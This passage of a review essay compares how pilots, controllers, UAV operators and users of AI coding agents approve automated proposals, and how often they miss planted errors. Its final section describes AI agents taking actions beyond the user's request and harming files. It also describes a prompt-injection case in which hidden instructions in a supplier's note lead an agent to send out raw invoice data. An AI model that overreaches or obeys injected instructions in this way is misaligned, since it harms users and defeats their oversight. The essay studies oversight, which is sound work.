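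The conformance experiments can't show how serious this problem is. All the advice in them was safe, so they measured false rejections but not approvals of dangerous proposals. Higher acceptance of advice that resembles the controllers' own solutions could mean that they recognize more easily that it is sound. It could also mean that they are more willing to accept anything familiar, in which case they would approve more of the wrong advisories too.

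As a rough illustration of the second possibility, suppose that 10 of every 100 advisories are wrong and that conformance raises acceptance of both sound and wrong advisories by the 18 percentage points seen at Shannon. Controllers would then accept about 16 more sound advisories and about 2 more wrong ones. This would be worthwhile only if approving a wrong advisory did less than nine times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. After rejecting a sound advisory, the controller often only has to take the time to find another solution, while approving a wrong one can put two aircraft on a collision course.

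Researchers could test which possibility is right by planting wrong advisories in both conditions, some that follow the controller's habits and some that don't. If controllers missed more of the ones that follow their habits, conformance would be making approval less reliable while increasing acceptance.

Familiar advice still has advantages. The Shannon controllers responded to it about a second faster, and in a busy sector they could spend the time saved on harder cases. It may also make controllers more willing to use the aid, which can't help them if they refuse to use it. But advice that suits one controller may confuse the next, who has to take over the traffic and understand what the first was doing.

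Westin and colleagues propose introducing an aid with high conformance, then lowering the conformance as controllers come to trust the aid, so that it can gradually teach them better solutions. But the controllers would have formed that trust while the advice resembled their own work, and would carry it over to unfamiliar proposals that they could no longer check just by comparing them with what they would have done. In his thesis, Westin raises the ethical concern that personalized systems can influence trust independently of how well they perform. Controllers seem open to such aids, but according to CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, those in MAHALO were less keen on accepting every solution without inspecting it first.

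## Experiments that compare approval with letting the automation act

Pilots and controllers who must approve automated proposals accept some wrong ones and reject some sound ones. These errors are a reason to give up approval only if another arrangement does better. The main alternative is management by exception, in which the automation acts unless a person intervenes. The surveyed pilots favored it when they were busy. It spares people from approving every action, but they have to decide when to step in.

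### Stepping in early or late

Dekker and Woods studied that decision in a NASA-funded project on free flight, under which controllers would take over only when something went wrong. No such system existed yet, so they invented incidents that could happen in one and asked working professionals to resolve them.

Four controllers, a pilot and a dispatcher considered one incident using a picture of a future radar screen. The controllers averaged almost 14 years in the job, and all the participants had prepared with mock pages from future rule books. In the incident, two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft's radio failed. The aircraft had just reported starting a climb, and its altitude reports had also stopped, so nobody knew how high it was. Its destination was the airline's home base, but the crew might land somewhere nearer.

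One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft immediately and keep them five miles apart. Others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might space the aircraft twice as far apart as necessary. The rules also allowed controllers to have every pilot announce each maneuver in advance, but a controller busy with an emergency would have no time to listen. Taking control of only the nearest aircraft would leave them mixed in with others whose pilots were still choosing their own routes. A general warning would help little when nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going.

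The group did not agree on any of these. One controller finally suggested that the incoming pilots would see the aircraft better on their collision-avoidance displays. But the failure might also have affected the silent aircraft's collision-avoidance equipment, so those displays may not have been reliable.

Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. A controller who steps in early doesn't yet know which aircraft the problem will affect, and so has to restrict many of them. This creates a lot of sudden work, delays other flights and annoys pilots who see no reason for the restrictions. A controller who waits will know more but have less time to act, and may be able to redirect only a few aircraft.

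Alarms don't remove the dilemma, because an early alarm may interrupt controllers before there is a clear reason to act, and a late one leaves them with a situation that is already getting worse. Experience may not help much either. After a close call, controllers would probably step in sooner, but then they wouldn't find out whether the conflict would have happened anyway, and they might drift back to waiting. Dekker and Woods recommended that automation continually show how hard it is working to stay on target, so that its supervisor could look into a problem before having to take over.

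In this structured exercise, no group handled the same incident under consent, so the results show that stepping in is hard but not that it is harder than approving. The participants had a still picture and no time limit, and the controllers were supervising pilots rather than software. Consent might have avoided part of the dilemma, because a controller who approves every route change already has control of the traffic, but free flight was supposed to reduce that workload.

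### Comparisons with remotely piloted aircraft

Most of the controlled comparisons come from research on remotely piloted aircraft, also called unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs). Armed forces wanted one person to supervise several UAVs, so it mattered in practice whether the automation waited for that person's consent or acted unless they objected.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people supervise up to four simulated aircraft under manual control, consent or exception, and varied the reliability of the decision aid. In a review of such experiments, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) report that consent produced the best performance, the best situation awareness and the most trust. People who have to act on every proposal may keep up with events better.

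It is unclear whether a 2004 follow-up experiment confirmed this. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite both experiments as favoring consent, but Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, write that the later one found no difference. Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences & Automation Management*, writes that the 2004 experiment found higher workload and poorer performance under exception. None of these accounts reports how many of the aid's errors people caught or whether the participants were trained pilots. The 2002 result is therefore some evidence for consent, but it provides little evidence about how well approval works as a check on errors.

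*The Effect of Level of Automation and Operator-to-Vehicle Ratio on Operator Workload* (Wasson, 2005) reports an experiment that varied both the arrangement and the number of aircraft per person. *Effects of System Automation Management Strategies and Multi-mission Operator-to-vehicle Ratio* (Liu, Wasson and Vincenzi, 2009) seems to describe the same experiment. Reynolds later repeated one of Wasson's missions and quoted the earlier averages for comparison.

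In that mission, an aircraft followed a preset route and sent back 15 pictures of ground vehicles. Software drew red boxes around the vehicles it identified as threats, and it was right 80 percent of the time. Under consent, the participant had to accept or reject each picture. Under exception, the software's choice took effect after 15 seconds unless the participant acted first or pressed a hold button. Participants also had to respond to a warning light and to intruding aircraft.

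| | Wasson, consent | Wasson, exception | Reynolds, consent | Reynolds, exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures judged correctly | 89% | 88% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Time per picture | 4.6 s | 6.0 s | 3.5 s | 3.7 s |
| Response to warning light | 8.9 s | 11.0 s | 8.4 s | 8.1 s |
| Response to intruding aircraft | 8.8 s | 8.0 s | 7.5 s | 6.9 s |

Reynolds tested 24 university students: eight learning to fly, eight studying air traffic control and eight studying human factors. Each student used both consent and exception. No difference between the two was statistically significant, and average workload was almost the same (37.8 and 38.6 on a 100-point scale). Accuracy scores varied so little that the true difference is unlikely to be more than about two percentage points.

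The students hardly ever used management by exception as intended. They usually dealt with a picture long before the 15 seconds ran out, and none of them let the software act more than once. Most thought the automatic option was more of a nuisance than a help. Like the Shannon controllers, they were doing much the same job under both arrangements, so their results don't show that the choice of arrangement is unimportant.

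Wasson's participants may have left more to the software. They took 1.4 seconds longer per picture under exception, about what one would expect if they let two of the 15 pictures time out and handled the rest at their usual speed. Leaving two pictures to software that was right 80 percent of the time would also lower their accuracy by about one percentage point, as in the table. Such small differences could easily be chance, but they illustrate how exception reduces both work and accuracy when the person is better at the task than the software.

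The students in Reynolds's experiment were clearly better at catching mistakes. If the software got three of the 15 pictures wrong, they must have caught at least about three-quarters of its mistakes to reach 95 percent, a far larger share than the pilots over Denver caught before accepting clearances. The students probably did better because the check was easy. Threats and harmless vehicles had different colors, so the picture usually contained everything they needed. The $100 prize for the best performer probably helped too.

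### When nobody answers in time

Consent and exception differ mainly in whether unanswered proposals are carried out, so the earlier comparison of harms applies to those proposals. If an aid is right 80 percent of the time, exception is the better default unless carrying out a wrong proposal does more than four times as much harm as failing to carry out a sound one.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, the system was operating by exception, and its crews had about 15 seconds to veto a launch. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the crews lacked training. Under consent, a crew that was still unsure after 15 seconds would not have fired. But a crew that believed the display might still have approved the launch, and if the target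 had been an enemy missile, waiting could have been fatal.

People are most likely to leave proposals unanswered when they are overloaded. Cummings and Mitchell overloaded participants by having each one supervise four armed aircraft. The 12 participants were students and military personnel, chosen for their military, flying or UAV experience. They flew two half-hour missions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13.

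One version of the software armed and fired the weapons by itself, and the participant had up to 30 seconds to veto each action. Another predicted when the participant would be too busy and suggested changing the schedule, but the participant still armed and fired the weapons by hand. The other two showed the schedule as a table or a timeline and made no suggestions.

With seven events, all four versions worked about equally well. With 13 events, people who received scheduling suggestions did significantly worse than everyone else, including those working by exception. Cummings and Mitchell treat this as a poor result for consent, but the version they tested was a weak example of consent because the software suggested changes to a schedule and didn't ask for approval to fire. The result is better evidence against a distracting display than against asking for approval. Participants responded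 to the software's warnings by repeatedly requesting later deadlines for their targets, which took time away from the attacks already under way, and they gave distant, unreliable predictions as much weight as near ones.

The experiment is slightly more informative about errors. Chat messages sometimes canceled a target, and a participant who overlooked the message could destroy that target by mistake. Participants did this once in the easier missions and seven times in the harder ones. Those working by exception made more of these mistakes than those with the timeline or the scheduling suggestions, and Cummings and Mitchell concluded that the people working by exception had become complacent.

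However, participants who had only the table also made more of these mistakes, and complacency about automatic firing can't explain theirs, because they fired every weapon themselves. The differences between versions were not statistically significant, and with only three people using each version, one inattentive participant could have produced much of the pattern.

### How many aircraft one person can supervise

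The strongest practical argument for management by exception is that having to approve everything limits how much one person can supervise. In their review, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared nine sets of results and recorded the largest number of vehicles that people controlled effectively. The limit was four or five when the automation needed consent for the main decisions and gave some help with navigation. It rose to between eight and twelve only when the automation could handle navigation or mission decisions without waiting for approval.

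The comparison mixes very different tasks, and the researchers had to estimate the level of automation in each study afterwards. Approval also may not be what limits how many vehicles one person can supervise. In the study with the highest figure, people supervised twelve Tomahawk missiles and still approved the main mission decisions, but the missiles flew and navigated by themselves. One person may be able to approve important decisions for many vehicles if the automation handles everything else. Tomahawks are a favorable case, however, because they fly fast and don't come back, so there are few decisions to make along the way.

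Operators can also start approving proposals automatically when they have many to approve. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe work by Dunlap (2006) in which operators approved attack plans for groups of four, six and eight aircraft. The operators got into the habit of "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and attacks on non-targets increased at the higher levels of automation. Dunlap's final design gave each operator no more than four aircraft. An organization that adds aircraft without reducing the number of approvals may therefore end up with operators who approve proposals without really evaluating them.

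Even under management by exception, one person can supervise only so many aircraft, because an aircraft that needs help has to wait until the supervisor notices. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a mathematical model of management by exception included the delays that occur when operators lose track of the situation. With these delays, the number of aircraft one person could handle was 36 percent lower than in a model that ignored waiting. A limit of twelve aircraft, for example, would fall to seven or eight.

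Results also get worse before a person reaches the limit of how many aircraft they can keep flying. Another model in the review included missed targets and delays as well as fuel. In that model, the best number of armed aircraft per person was between two and four, and performance fell significantly beyond about five.

### No direct test with airline pilots or controllers

Management by consent did better in the 2002 experiment, where people supervised up to four aircraft. Management by exception works better when one person can't answer all the proposals and a wrong action does limited harm, although that conclusion rests more on the capacity estimates than on direct comparisons. Some participants in the UAV experiments had flying experience, but a student pilot looking at pictures of vehicles is doing a very different job from an airline crew checking a clearance.

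A literature search found no experiment that adequately compared the two arrangements with airline pilots or licensed controllers under time pressure. The Shannon experiment came closest, but its controllers seldom let the time run out. All its advisories were also safe, so it could not have shown which arrangement lets more errors through.

A useful experiment would keep pilots or controllers busy enough to leave some proposals unanswered, and would plant errors in some of the proposals. The researchers would need to record separately which errors people approved and which took effect because nobody answered. They would also need to count the sound proposals that expired because the automation needed consent and nobody gave it in time.

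## What the simulators could not show

Most of what researchers know about approval comes from small groups of people in simulators, judging errors that the researchers chose. These experiments can't show how often pilots would miss a real error on an ordinary flight, which an airline needs to know if it relies on their approval. Still, some of the effects they found are large enough to take seriously outside the laboratory.

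### How much sixty wrong clearances can establish

The table adds a 95 percent confidence interval to each of Chandra's miss rates. The interval is the range of true miss rates reasonably consistent with the count.

| Delivery | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 1 of 19 | 5% | 0.1% to 26% |
| Text | 3 of 20 | 15% | 3% to 38% |
| Graphics | 4 of 21 | 19% | 5% to 42% |

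Every rate from 6 to 26 percent lies inside all three intervals, so the three methods could easily be equally good. If voice and graphics were equally good, voice would still come out at least this far ahead by chance about one time in five. Chandra would have needed roughly 85 wrong amendments for each method, about four times as many as she had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference if the true rates were 5 and 19 percent.

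Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The calculation treats the 60 amendments as independent tests, but they came from only six pilots, and a pilot who misses one error may well be more likely to miss others.

The larger effects are less likely to be due to chance. The pilots accepted 44 of the 60 wrong amendments before recognizing the problem, a rate of 73 percent with an interval of 60 to 84 percent. So these pilots, in this simulator, almost certainly tended to accept wrong amendments before noticing the problem. The rise in stalls from 30 to 89 percent when the icing aid was wrong is also unlikely to be a result of small numbers.

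### Simplified cockpits and chosen errors

The MIT experiments used part-task simulators, which reproduce only the equipment needed for the task being studied. Each pilot used an awkward keyboard and had no second airline pilot to consult.

*An Investigation of Flight Deck Data Link in the Terminal Area* (Martin, Dulchinos and colleagues, 2013) came much closer to real flying. Ten airline crews flew into San Francisco in a NASA Boeing 747-400 simulator that met the Federal Aviation Administration's Level D standard. The pilots averaged ten years of experience with data link and followed their own airlines' procedures. They took 34.2 seconds on average to answer a data link message, compared with 4.0 seconds for a voice instruction.

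The crews took even longer over messages they could autoload, although other studies had found that autoloading saved time. Martin and colleagues suggest the crews may have examined these messages more carefully. Another possibility is that the loadable messages contained routes, which take longer to consider anyway. The researchers planted no wrong clearances, so this more realistic experiment shows how long crews take to answer but not how many errors they would catch.

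Procedures have also changed since the MIT experiments. With voice and text, Chandra's pilots accepted a clearance first and typed it in afterwards. Crews over the North Atlantic now load a data-linked route and check it before accepting it. ICAO's *OESB* (2025), a bulletin on oceanic errors from the International Civil Aviation Organization, tells them to load and check the route, accept it, and then activate it. IATA's *Gander CPDLC Route Clearance Uplinks* (2026), a briefing from the airlines' trade association, tells them to activate it after the check but before accepting it.

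That order might help pilots catch some errors earlier, since Chandra's pilots caught most of the errors they had accepted by voice or text once they started working with the route. But it wouldn't solve the problem, because her graphical version showed the loaded route before acceptance and pilots still accepted most of the wrong amendments.

The lack of real danger is harder to account for. A pilot in a simulator has less to lose by accepting a bad route, which encourages less careful checking, but also knows that researchers are watching, which encourages more. The experiments didn't measure either effect.

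An overall detection rate depends on both the pilots and the errors the researchers chose. Hahn and Hansman's pilots detected 96 percent of weather errors and 55 percent of routing errors. At those rates, the overall rate would have been about 92 percent if nine in ten of the planted errors had concerned weather, and about 59 percent if nine in ten had concerned routing. An overall rate therefore applies to real flights only if the mix of errors is similar.

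### When nearly every proposal is sound

The experiments also contained far more errors than ordinary flights do. Chandra planned one wrong amendment in three, and Hahn and Hansman planned two in five. Suppose that in ordinary use 1 proposal in 1,000 is wrong, and that a person detects 55 percent of wrong proposals and refuses 2 percent of sound ones. The table compares the results for 1,000 proposals with those for the same person in an experiment where two in five are wrong.

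| Per 1,000 proposals | Two fifths wrong | 1 in 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 400 | 1 |
| Errors caught | 220 | 0.55 |
| Sound proposals refused | 12 | 20 |
| Refusals that are correct | 95% | 3% |

The person is equally good at the task in both columns, but when errors are rare, the person refuses about 36 sound proposals for every error caught. This is called the base-rate problem. An experimenter who saw only the first column might conclude that a refusal nearly always means the proposal is wrong.

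Thirty-six false rejections may still be acceptable if each requires only a short conversation with the controller. The real figure also depends on what counts as wrong. The clearances that pilots in Chandra's survey said they rejected presumably included outright mistakes as well as routes that were merely inconvenient or unsuitable for their aircraft.

People probably also get worse at detecting errors when errors are rare. A pilot who objects and nearly always learns that the clearance was fine has good reason to object less often. Suppose the false rejection rate then falls from 2 percent to 0.5 percent and detection falls from 55 to 40 percent. The pilot now refuses only about 12 sound proposals for each error caught. The pilot makes fewer mistakes overall but misses more of the errors that approval is supposed to stop.

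The closest evidence comes from *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka. Eighty students did a simplified flying task in which they tracked a target and responded to gauges and points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, while students without it missed 0.18.

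Without the aid, students had to watch for everything, but with it they had to notice only six events in a hundred for themselves, and they seem to have looked less carefully. The experiment changed both whether students had an aid and how often they had to notice events themselves, so it cannot separate the two effects. Having an aid may reduce vigilance however often it fails. Overall, the aid still raised correct responses from about 84 to 89 in 100.

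The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though they knew the gauges were always accurate. Students who thought the aid erred more often tended to follow fewer of its wrong instructions (a correlation of −0.44). This fits the view that people who rarely encounter errors check less, as does the sharp drop in performance that Wickens found when a conflict aid failed for the first time. But the correlation doesn't prove that expecting errors makes people catch them.

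About 6 percent of the instructions in Skitka's experiment were wrong, which is still sixty times the rate in the example. At the example's rate of 1 error in 1,000, researchers would need 50,000 proposals to observe 50 errors. Hahn and Hansman's pilots received about 15 amendments an hour, so at that pace the experiment would take more than 3,300 hours. Planting many errors is a sensible way to save simulator time, but it probably makes people look more vigilant than they would be in service.

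### Whether a second person catches more

Airliners fly with two pilots, but many of the experiments tested one person at a time. A second pilot could, in principle, make approval much safer. If two people each miss half the errors, and their misses are independent, only a quarter of the errors will get past both.

Skitka tested this in a second experiment, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. On average, participants followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and pairs and individuals did not differ significantly. If the two members of a pair had checked independently, and either could have stopped a mistake, the pairs should have followed fewer than two of the six. Pairs were also no better than individuals at noticing events that the aid failed to announce.

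The participants were students, not trained crews. One operated the controls while the other helped monitor and worked through 75 multiplication problems, so the second person could give monitoring only part of their attention. But pilots on a real flight deck also divide their attention, and the lack of any measurable benefit is discouraging.

Telling students that they must verify every instruction didn't help significantly, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the instructions on the screen. Students who had learned about the specific ways people over-rely on automation did better, but they still followed more than four in ten of the wrong instructions. They followed 2.59 on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training.

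*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) also reported that teams and individuals were equally likely to err. It seems to be the published version of the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation. In a related NASA simulation, professional pilots working in pairs also over-relied on the automation, but no pilots were tested alone, so the study can't show how much the second pilot helped.

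Data link may also weaken the second check because a message reaches only the pilot who reads it, unless that pilot passes it on. Over the radio, both pilots can hear the clearance. In *Flight Crew Cooperation during live Controller-Pilot Datalink Communication trials*, Goteman and Dekker watched how crews handled data link messages on ten airline flights in northern Europe. The pilots had received no instructions on dividing the work, but on eight of the flights the pilot handling the messages read them aloud before replying.

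On the other two flights, pilots sometimes accepted a clearance without telling their colleague, mostly when they were busy. On one flight, a clearance to fly directly to another point arrived while the captain was talking to the cabin crew. The copilot accepted it immediately to avoid interrupting, and the captain checked what had happened only afterward, as soon as the conversation ended. Ten flights are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest that crews are most likely to skip the second check when workload is high, which is also when a single pilot is least reliable.

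ICAO now advises both pilots to read each message silently and independently, then confirm that they understand it the same way. This is close to what Baker and colleagues recommended.

### Errors on real flights

Operational experience supports some of the laboratory findings, but the errors that have recently caused the most trouble differ somewhat from the ones most experimenters planted.

In 2022, there were twenty recorded cases of aircraft leaving Teterboro Airport in New Jersey and flying into the arrival corridor for nearby Newark. The FAA's *Recommended Procedures for Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) and Partial Re-route*, an alert from August 2023, explains the probable cause. The crews had received a revised route by data link. Pilots must then re-enter the departure procedure into the FMS by hand, and these crews hadn't done so, although the message included a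 prompt to load the new route. The clearances were sound, but the aircraft didn't follow them, much as in Olson's implementation conflicts.

A larger problem appeared over the North Atlantic after December 2024, when the control center at Gander, Canada, stopped giving every eastbound flight a separate clearance to cross the ocean. Crews would fly the route they already had unless a controller sent a change by data link. The change message read "CLEARED TO [named point] VIA ROUTE CLEARANCE". Some aircraft displayed the full route only after the pilot pressed a key to load it, and some crews mistook the message for permission to fly straight to the named point.

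NAT IMG's *OCR Update from Canada* (2025), a paper Canada presented to an international planning group, reports that controllers prevented 115 aircraft from leaving their cleared routes in the first four months of the new procedure, compared with 88 in the previous six years. The comparison probably exaggerates the increase, because the earlier count covered only Gander's oceanic airspace and Canada was monitoring the new procedure especially closely. Another eight aircraft did leave their routes.

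Gander handled 69,375 eastbound flights in those four months, so controllers prevented about one deviation for every 600 flights. But most flights never received a route change. Controllers sent 89 changes on three days in March. If those days were typical, they sent about 920 in the whole month. They prevented 54 deviations that month, or about six for every 100 changes. This estimate is rough, because a few of the deviations may have had other causes, but it is a better guide to how crews handled the messages than the rate per flight. Of the 89 changes, 71 also led to a radio conversation.

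At the end of March, NAT IMG listed the apparent causes of 15 deviations prevented over three days. In five cases the crew had loaded only part of the route, and in one they had read the message as a clearance to fly direct. Three may have started with flight planning or the controllers' computer system.

These cases show that pilots may accept a proposal without understanding it, particularly when the display hides part of it. The clearances were generally sound, so the cases can't show how well pilots detect wrong ones.

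The Gander cases also show a safeguard that the experiments left out. About five minutes after a crew accepts a new route, the controller asks the aircraft to report the route in its FMS, so that the ground system can compare it with the clearance. But according to FAA's *North Atlantic (NAT): Failure to Promptly/Correctly Load Controller-Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, a notice from January 2026, some crews answered before they had loaded the full route, which set off alerts and distracted controllers. The check also can't reveal a mistake in the clearance itself, because a wrong route would match the clearance if the crew loaded it correctly.

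In spring 2025, NAV CANADA, which runs the Gander center, went back to giving these route changes by voice. The 2026 IATA briefing describes a return to data link, with changes that make the routes easier to load. Each new route now ends at a point already in the flight plan, so the FMS no longer leaves a gap after it. The briefing gives no figures on whether crews now make fewer mistakes.

Catching some errors still depends on the crew noticing what the FMS has done. ICAO's *CPDLC Uplink Issue Caused by Duplicate 5LNC* (2026) describes correct clearances that loaded incorrectly because two navigation points had the same five-letter name. Some FMSs picked the wrong point, and aircraft unexpectedly left their cleared routes. This could happen with points more than 1,000 nautical miles apart. A pilot who compared only the names in the clearance and the FMS would find that they matched. The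 map would help more, because it would show the route bending toward a point in the wrong place.

Older reports contain more ordinary reading mistakes. *Flightcrew Human Factors in Message Complexity and Clearance Negotiation* (Cardosi and Lennertz, 2022) reviewed more than 4,000 official reports of incidents over oceans and on routes between airports. In several cases, pilots read what they expected to see and, for example, took a controller's question as permission to change altitude. The most common data link error involved conditional clearances, which tell the crew to do something later. In an example from ICAO, a crew received a message at about 11:33 telling them to climb at 12:05. They accepted it and began climbing about a minute later.

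In *CPDLC Domestic Operational Issues* (2023), a bulletin from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, one pilot admitted that the crew had loaded a new route without reading the whole message, which took them off course. This is about as close to uncritical approval as an incident report can come, and we know about it only because the pilot reported it.

Researchers cannot calculate a miss rate for wrong proposals from any of these sources. A crew that spots a bad clearance and asks for another may have no incident to report, and nobody counts a harmless mistake that goes unnoticed. The reports therefore contain real errors but not the total number of chances to catch them. In simulator studies, researchers know exactly how many errors they planted, but they have to invent those errors.

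Airlines could bring simulator experiments closer to real operations by planting an occasional wrong clearance, based on errors from incident reports, in pilots' regular simulator training. Crews would have familiar equipment and a real colleague beside them. Each pilot could encounter the errors only rarely, and thousands of training sessions would still produce enough cases to analyze.

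## Approving the actions of AI agents

People now approve automated proposals outside aviation too, including those of AI agents. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks by operating other software. Coding agents, for example, edit files and run commands, and their users often have to approve these actions. Researchers have begun to test how well people do this, sometimes by planting errors, as aviation researchers did.

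### Permission prompts and plans

In its manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, according to the company's post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Each request, called a permission prompt, shows one action, and the agent waits until the user allows or refuses it. With plan approval, the agent lists its intended steps, and the user accepts, changes or rejects the list before the work starts. Some agents use both. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a web-browsing agent whose users can edit its plan and must later approve any irreversible action.

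Both kinds of approval involve much the same steps as approving a clearance.

| Step | Permission prompt | Plan approval |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the proposal | Read a command, often a single line | Read a list of steps in ordinary language |
| Compare it with the situation | Recall the task and what the agent has done so far | Compare the steps with the original request |
| Predict the result | Work out what the command will do | Work out how the agent will carry out each step |
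| Monitor | Check the effect of one action | Watch the whole task, or answer further prompts |

Approving a plan is like accepting a new route. The user has a good chance of noticing a goal conflict, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that approving a plan can't reveal an error in the details of a command. For example, an agent may propose a sound plan to delete old log files and then delete files from the wrong folder.

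A permission prompt appears at the right time to catch that implementation conflict, but it often shows too little information. Most prompts in commercial products display only the raw command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyzes 290 reports of agents harming files, gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a command that looks routine but runs whatever the file contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to the harm in 31 of those reports, and automatic approval contributed in 80.

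### Approval rates in everyday use

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 percent of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex, though it also says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users read the proposals, because it also depends on how many are bad. If 3 percent are bad and users reject exactly those, they approve 97 percent and make no mistakes. If 30 percent are bad and users reject only a tenth of those, they also approve 97 percent, but 27 percent of all proposals are bad ones they approved. Similarly, the airline pilots in Chandra's survey said they rejected few clearances, but that doesn't show they weren't reading them.

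The gap between prompts and plans is just as hard to interpret. Users may check plans more carefully, or plans may need changing more often. Users may also reject a plan to ask for a revision.

Users' reports of their own habits are better evidence that some approvals are uncritical. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 percent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers of safety-critical systems reported the habit more often than others for six of the seven types of action. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time.

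Many users also turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. In an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share was over 40 percent by a user's 750th session, according to the software company Cosmic's description of the same study. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. These users have moved from management by consent to management by exception, as the surveyed pilots wanted to do when they were busy.

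In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many users. In this third arrangement, a separate AI classifier checks each action, blocks the ones it classes as dangerous and lets the rest go ahead.

### Dangerous commands and unsafe requests

Anthropic compared auto mode with human approval using 1,053 paid professional testers, far more people than in any of the simulator experiments. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent).

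The sample is large enough that chance can't explain the result, but the setting may have lowered the human score. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a destructive command wouldn't have damaged anything they cared about. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify, and it didn't publish how many safe commands the testers or the classifier refused. One customer reported blocks in about 10 percent of sessions, so the classifier lets most work through, but nobody has said how many of those blocks were false rejections.

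The testers would also have added little as a second check, since they refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they should have refused about 16. People might do better if they saw only the few commands a classifier was unsure about, but this experiment didn't test that.

Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and the flagged sessions may not be typical of either mode.

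A plain approval prompt sometimes leaves out what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless. Unlike most of the errors planted in the flight experiments, this one comes from an attacker, who can make it hard to notice.

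Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
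| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The volunteers approved far fewer unsafe requests when they could see the instructions and the history. Telling them the consequence, such as that the file contained raw invoice data, may have helped further, but the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. The statements shown to volunteers were always correct, whereas the software meant to generate them detected only 89.2 percent of violations in a separate test.

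The fullest display led people to refuse sound requests slightly more often, and each decision took 17 seconds longer than with the plain prompt. These drawbacks are small for an occasional payment or message, but over a hundred prompts in a coding session, the delay adds up to nearly half an hour.

People can approve a request even when it plainly goes beyond the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Yan estimates that participants who decided on each action separately approved about 40 percent of those seven. Olson's pilots often missed the extra things their automation did, but these participants saw a separate prompt for each extra action.

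Another group in Yan's experiment first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group let through about 20 percentage points more of the overreaching actions. Most of their rules required the agent to ask first, and of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked. Yan compared whole systems, so the reason for the increase is unclear, but fewer prompts alone did not make people more careful.

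### Plans that looked complete

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people six everyday tasks and an agent built on the older language model GPT-3.5. Three of the agent's plans were sound and three were faulty. Some people could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

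On the faulty plans, only 3 to 27 percent of people gave the right answer, depending on the task and the group. These figures make people look worse than they were, because a faulty plan could still succeed. In a credit card task, the agent working alone from a plan that people were supposed to distrust reached the correct result 78 percent of the time.

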